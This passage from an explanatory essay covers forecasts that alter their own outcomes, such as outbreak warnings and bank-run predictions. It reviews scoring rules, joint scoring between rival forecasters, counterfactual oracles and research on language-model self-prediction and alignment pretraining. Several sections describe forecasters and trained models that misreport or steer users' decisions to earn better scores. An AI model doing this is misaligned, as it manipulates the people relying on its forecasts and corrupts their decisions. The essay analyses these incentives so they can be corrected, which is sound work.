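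The bank example shows how much the choice of A matters. If the newspaper forecasts the chance of a run with and without a government guarantee of deposits, depositors still react to the forecast in either case, so it can still affect whether a run happens. Conditioning on how many depositors withdraw their money removes this influence, but a run is a mass of withdrawals, so the forecast becomes almost uninformative. A more useful forecast would give the chance that the bank becomes insolvent if depositors withdraw 5%, 20% or 50% of their money. Depositors would then know how strong the bank is, but not what other depositors will do, which they also want to know.

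Climate scientists accept a similar limit when they forecast temperatures for each of several pollution scenarios. Forecasters can also avoid the problem by predicting only the near future. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland that used forecast horizons too short for new public health measures to have much effect.

### Why the usual scores still fail

A forecaster may have no incentive to report a correct conditional forecast. Suppose an outbreak has a 90% chance without distancing and a 30% chance with it. If the forecaster reports this, the government imposes distancing, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecaster claims that distancing would make an outbreak 95% likely, the government does nothing. The accurate 90% forecast for no distancing then has an expected penalty of only 0.09, and nobody tests the false one. Boeken and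 colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on one road hard to predict. The forecaster can send everyone to a more predictable road by forecasting a terrible jam on the first.

In another of their examples, unlike in these cases, even the forecast that gets tested is wrong. An event has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. The decision-maker takes the second action only if the forecast for the first is at most 40% and the forecast for the second is at least 40%. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an expected penalty of 0.25. Forecasting 40% for both leads to the second action, where the true chance is 25%, but the expected penalty is only 0.21. If the decision-maker chooses at random a third of the time, honest forecasts still have the higher expected penalty, about 0.24 compared with 0.22.

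The general proof that no ordinary score can guarantee correct forecasts uses the same device. The forecaster faces a hard question if all its answers are correct, but an easy one if it answers that question slightly wrongly. The small error lowers its score less than the unavoidable uncertainty of the hard question would, so the forecaster scores better with the wrong answer.

### Scoring decisions, or scoring error alone

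One of Boeken and colleagues' remedies, which builds on work by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, is to score forecasters by how well the resulting decision turns out. Suppose an outbreak causes a loss of 1, distancing causes a loss of 0.2, and the government picks whichever option has the lower forecast loss. The forecaster's penalty is the actual loss. Honest forecasts lead to distancing, with an expected loss of 0.5 (0.3 from a possible outbreak plus 0.2 from distancing), while a false forecast that leads to inaction has an expected loss of 0.9. If the target is forecast-invariant and the decision-maker follows the forecast, correct forecasts always achieve the best possible score.

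Many incorrect forecasts also lead the government to impose distancing, such as a forecast of a 60% chance of an outbreak under distancing. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a strictly proper score, scaled down so that it can never outweigh the difference in value between two actions. Here that difference is 0.4, so adding 0.3 times the Brier penalty makes 30% the only best forecast for distancing. The forecast for inaction remains untested. The government must also state how bad an outbreak is compared with distancing, and know in advance roughly how much its options differ in value.

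Their other remedy charges forecasters only for squared error. A single outcome can't show how much of the Brier penalty came from error and how much from variance, but several outcomes can. If the event happens in a share p̂ of n cases that followed the same forecast f and the same action, the penalty is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The second term removes the effect of luck in the sample. Suppose ten similar towns receive the water-rationing forecast of 0.625, and seven of them have to ration. The penalty is 0.0056 − 0.0233, or about −0.018. Individual penalties can be negative, but on average they equal the squared gap between the forecast and the actual chance of rationing. The expected penalty is 0.0039 for a forecast of 0.625 and 0 for the accurate forecast of 2/3, reversing the Brier score's ranking of the two. Two cases are enough to give the right incentive, though a larger sample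 makes the penalty vary less.

This method requires that a correct forecast exist, but it doesn't require forecast-invariance. In the bank example, all three fixed points have an expected penalty of 0, so the forecaster no longer gains from confident forecasts but still has no reason to prefer calm to a run. Enough cases are also hard to find, because a single bank provides only one outcome and runs spread from bank to bank. Under the original outbreak rule, every outcome is certain, so there is no variance to remove. The least bad forecast is 0.5, as it was for Alice.

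An older method, from Yiling Chen and colleagues, divides each score by the probability of the action taken, so forecasts for rare actions count for more when those actions are taken. It works only if every action has some chance of being taken and the scorer can determine these chances. To use it, the government would sometimes have to leave people unprotected to check a forecast.

Conditioning also helps with retraining. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the target is forecast-invariant and every action keeps a nonzero probability, training on squared error produces the correct forecast in one round. That forecast is stable. When the loss is squared error alone, it is also optimal, so stability and optimality no longer conflict. The proof assumes that the model can represent the correct forecast, and Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

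### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes a way to remove the incentive to steer decisions without asking decision-makers to put a value on every outcome. Two or more forecasters predict what each possible action would lead to. After the decision, each forecaster's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the decision towards a predictable outcome raises everyone's accuracy, so no forecaster gains from it.

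The decision-maker relies on the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one forecaster falsely says that distancing leaves a 95% chance of an outbreak, while the other truthfully says 30%. The government uses the 30% forecast and imposes distancing, and the false forecast does worse by (0.95 − 0.3)², or about 0.42. If both tell the same lie, the government does nothing and they tie, but either could gain 0.42 by switching to the truth. In an equilibrium, no forecaster would gain by changing their report alone, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium.

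The table compares the expected penalties for honesty and for the false forecast in this example (lower is better).

| Method | Honest forecast | False forecast about distancing |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Cost of the decision | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Squared error alone | 0 | 0 |
| Joint scoring against an honest rival | 0 | 0.42 |

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring methods that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only this kind of competition achieves that. Forecasts for other actions can still be wrong, but a decision-maker who wants those to be honest too can choose at random among the acceptable actions, without risking a catastrophic one.

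Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained on ordinary accuracy, including accuracy gained by influencing the user's decision, learned to steer that decision. Their forecasts became more accurate for the actions taken but less accurate across all actions, and the user's benefit levelled off. With joint scoring, accuracy on both measures kept rising, as did the user's benefit. Joint scoring also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

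The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true chances. Real forecasters have different information, and two copies of one model may share a mistake that neither can gain by correcting. The models in Hudson's simulations disagreed slightly and still gave honest forecasts, but this is limited evidence about more complex settings.

Competition between forecasters can also determine whether the outcome is calm or a run, but for an arbitrary reason. Suppose depositors respond to the average of two unconditional forecasts, and each forecaster is scored on squared error relative to the other. If both publish 0.9, one of them can gain by switching to 0.1, because the average falls to 0.5 and the chance of a run to 0.476, which is slightly closer to 0.1 than to 0.9. If both publish 0.1, switching to 0.9 loses for the same reason, so the only equilibrium is for both to publish 0.1. But this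 result depends on the tipping point being 0.6, above which a forecast makes the chance of a run higher than the forecast itself. If the tipping point were 0.4, the same competition would lead both to publish 0.9, regardless of the effect on depositors.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", an AI system designed to forecast what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. The system answers a question and then usually shuts down with no reward before anyone reads the answer. In occasional, random "erasures", an automatic system instead hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Since only unread answers earn a reward, and an unread answer can't change the outcome, the oracle does best by forecasting what will happen if its answer stays hidden.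 *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a causal diagram in which the actual world, where people read the answer, has no influence on the reward.

In the outbreak example, the oracle predicts a certain outbreak, the government acts and no outbreak happens. The forecast is wrong about what follows its publication, but it works as a warning because it is right about the danger. In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run would be 20% if the newspaper printed nothing. The oracle gives that figure, and printing it lowers the chance to about 16%. With this response function, printing the unread chance never moves the chance of a run by more than about 8 percentage points. This approach avoids having to choose among fixed points, though the published figure is slightly wrong.

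Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast stayed hidden, the company's profit was a fixed number. If it was published, the profit became 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and an accurate published forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong, because profits came out 30% higher than forecast.

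The method works only for questions that an automatic system can check during an erasure. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must still test the treatment even if they haven't seen the answer. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could predict this and forecast a world where people read the second oracle's answer.

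Erasures can also do harm, since a government that hides one outbreak warning in a hundred will sometimes face an outbreak unprepared. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide a real warning. The answers then depend on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads them. Such a world may become difficult to model once people have relied on forecasts for years.

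### Publishing the expected effect, or no number

The newspaper could print both the 20% chance of a run had it said nothing and the lower chance now that it has published. The agency could say that an outbreak is certain if nothing is done, but that it expects its warning to lead to distancing that prevents one. Both parts of the warning are true if the government applies its 50% rule to the first. If it applies the rule to the second, the forecast of no outbreak leads to no distancing, so the outbreak happens and the forecast is again false. The government should therefore base its decision on a number that its response doesn't change.

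A forecaster who publishes a forecast's expected effect must know how people will react to the whole statement, and people's trust in the statement may be a poor guide to their reaction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people made the same choice over five rounds and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI followed a fixed policy and never updated its predictions, but people's choices moved towards them, and its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. People's estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 57.6%.

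Armstrong and O'Rourke also offer a test that a system could use to decide when to decline. They consider a question good to ask openly if giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Their worst case is a question whose answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. Both running examples fail the test, because "outbreak" stops being the best answer once someone gives it, and the newspaper may make "run" the best answer by printing it.

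The newspaper can reasonably decline to forecast, because it can print the bank's accounts and let depositors judge. If the agency declines, there will be an outbreak that a warning would have prevented. Withholding a forecast can also influence people. If the newspaper rates every bank except those where its forecast would affect the outcome, readers will treat a missing forecast as a bad sign. It would do better to decide in advance never to forecast runs on named banks.

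### What a system states and what it believes

All these rules apply to what a system publishes, which may differ from the credences it has, if it has any. For example, the agency's AI might publish a warning of an outbreak and then plan hospital staffing on the assumption that distancing will prevent one. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites an argument by Herrmann and Levinstein that we should attribute beliefs to a language model only if its states meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A single stated number can't show that a model meets all four conditions.

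Researchers can compare a model's statements with its behaviour or with signals inside it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks a model many different questions about the same case and checks whether a single hidden number can account for its answers and actions. That number should reconstruct the responses fairly well if the model acts as if it holds beliefs, but no number will if its behaviour is incoherent. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with signals inside 30 models and finds only weak agreement on individual questions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates probabilities from models' internal representations. It finds little exact coherence and warns against treating these estimates as direct observations of a unique set of credences.

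A rule that published numbers must match a system's "real" credences would therefore be hard to enforce. A more practical rule would require a system to state the number it relies on in its other answers and actions. Researchers can test whether it does. A fixed point can satisfy this rule, but the agency's warning satisfies it only if the system specifies which circumstances each number refers to.

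OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version's default behaviours included "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The first doesn't decide between forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, since both express the right amount of uncertainty. The second is more relevant because it seems to forbid choosing a forecast for its effect on depositors, but it doesn't settle which figure to print when every available figure will change their minds.

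### Models that predict themselves

A language model's forecast of its own behaviour might also alter that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether 12 models could predict how they would act in nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between models' self-descriptions and their measured behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when models saw the exact test questions, but they did just as well when asked about capable AI agents in general.

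Blandfort and Pawar then trained each of four models to predict how often it answered yes to various kinds of questions, using records of its own behaviour. All four became better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed how they answered. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often a model affirmed a behaviour when "yes" was the affirming answer than when "no" was. Training shifted this gap by only 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B but by 0.27 for Llama-3.3-70B, so Llama had partly learned to predict how it had answered before the training.

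Training a model on a record of its behaviour can change that behaviour, which Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed-point problem. A model would reach a fixed point if the training left its behaviour as recorded, and Gemma nearly did so after one round. Unlike a bank run, the change did not come from people acting on predictions. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that it happens because a model's behaviour and its knowledge of itself depend on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

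Other people's descriptions of AI can have a similar effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on ordinary text and tested them on scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful action. The standard model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. A developer who adds documents about well-behaved AI is choosing descriptions for their effects, as the newspaper would be if it printed 0.1 to keep depositors calm.

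The harmful effect was weaker and narrower. On questions about situations that the added documents didn't cover, the documents about bad behaviour made no difference, while those about good behaviour reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%. Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training in safety and helpfulness, after which the model trained on extra stories about bad behaviour chose harmful actions less often than the standard model.
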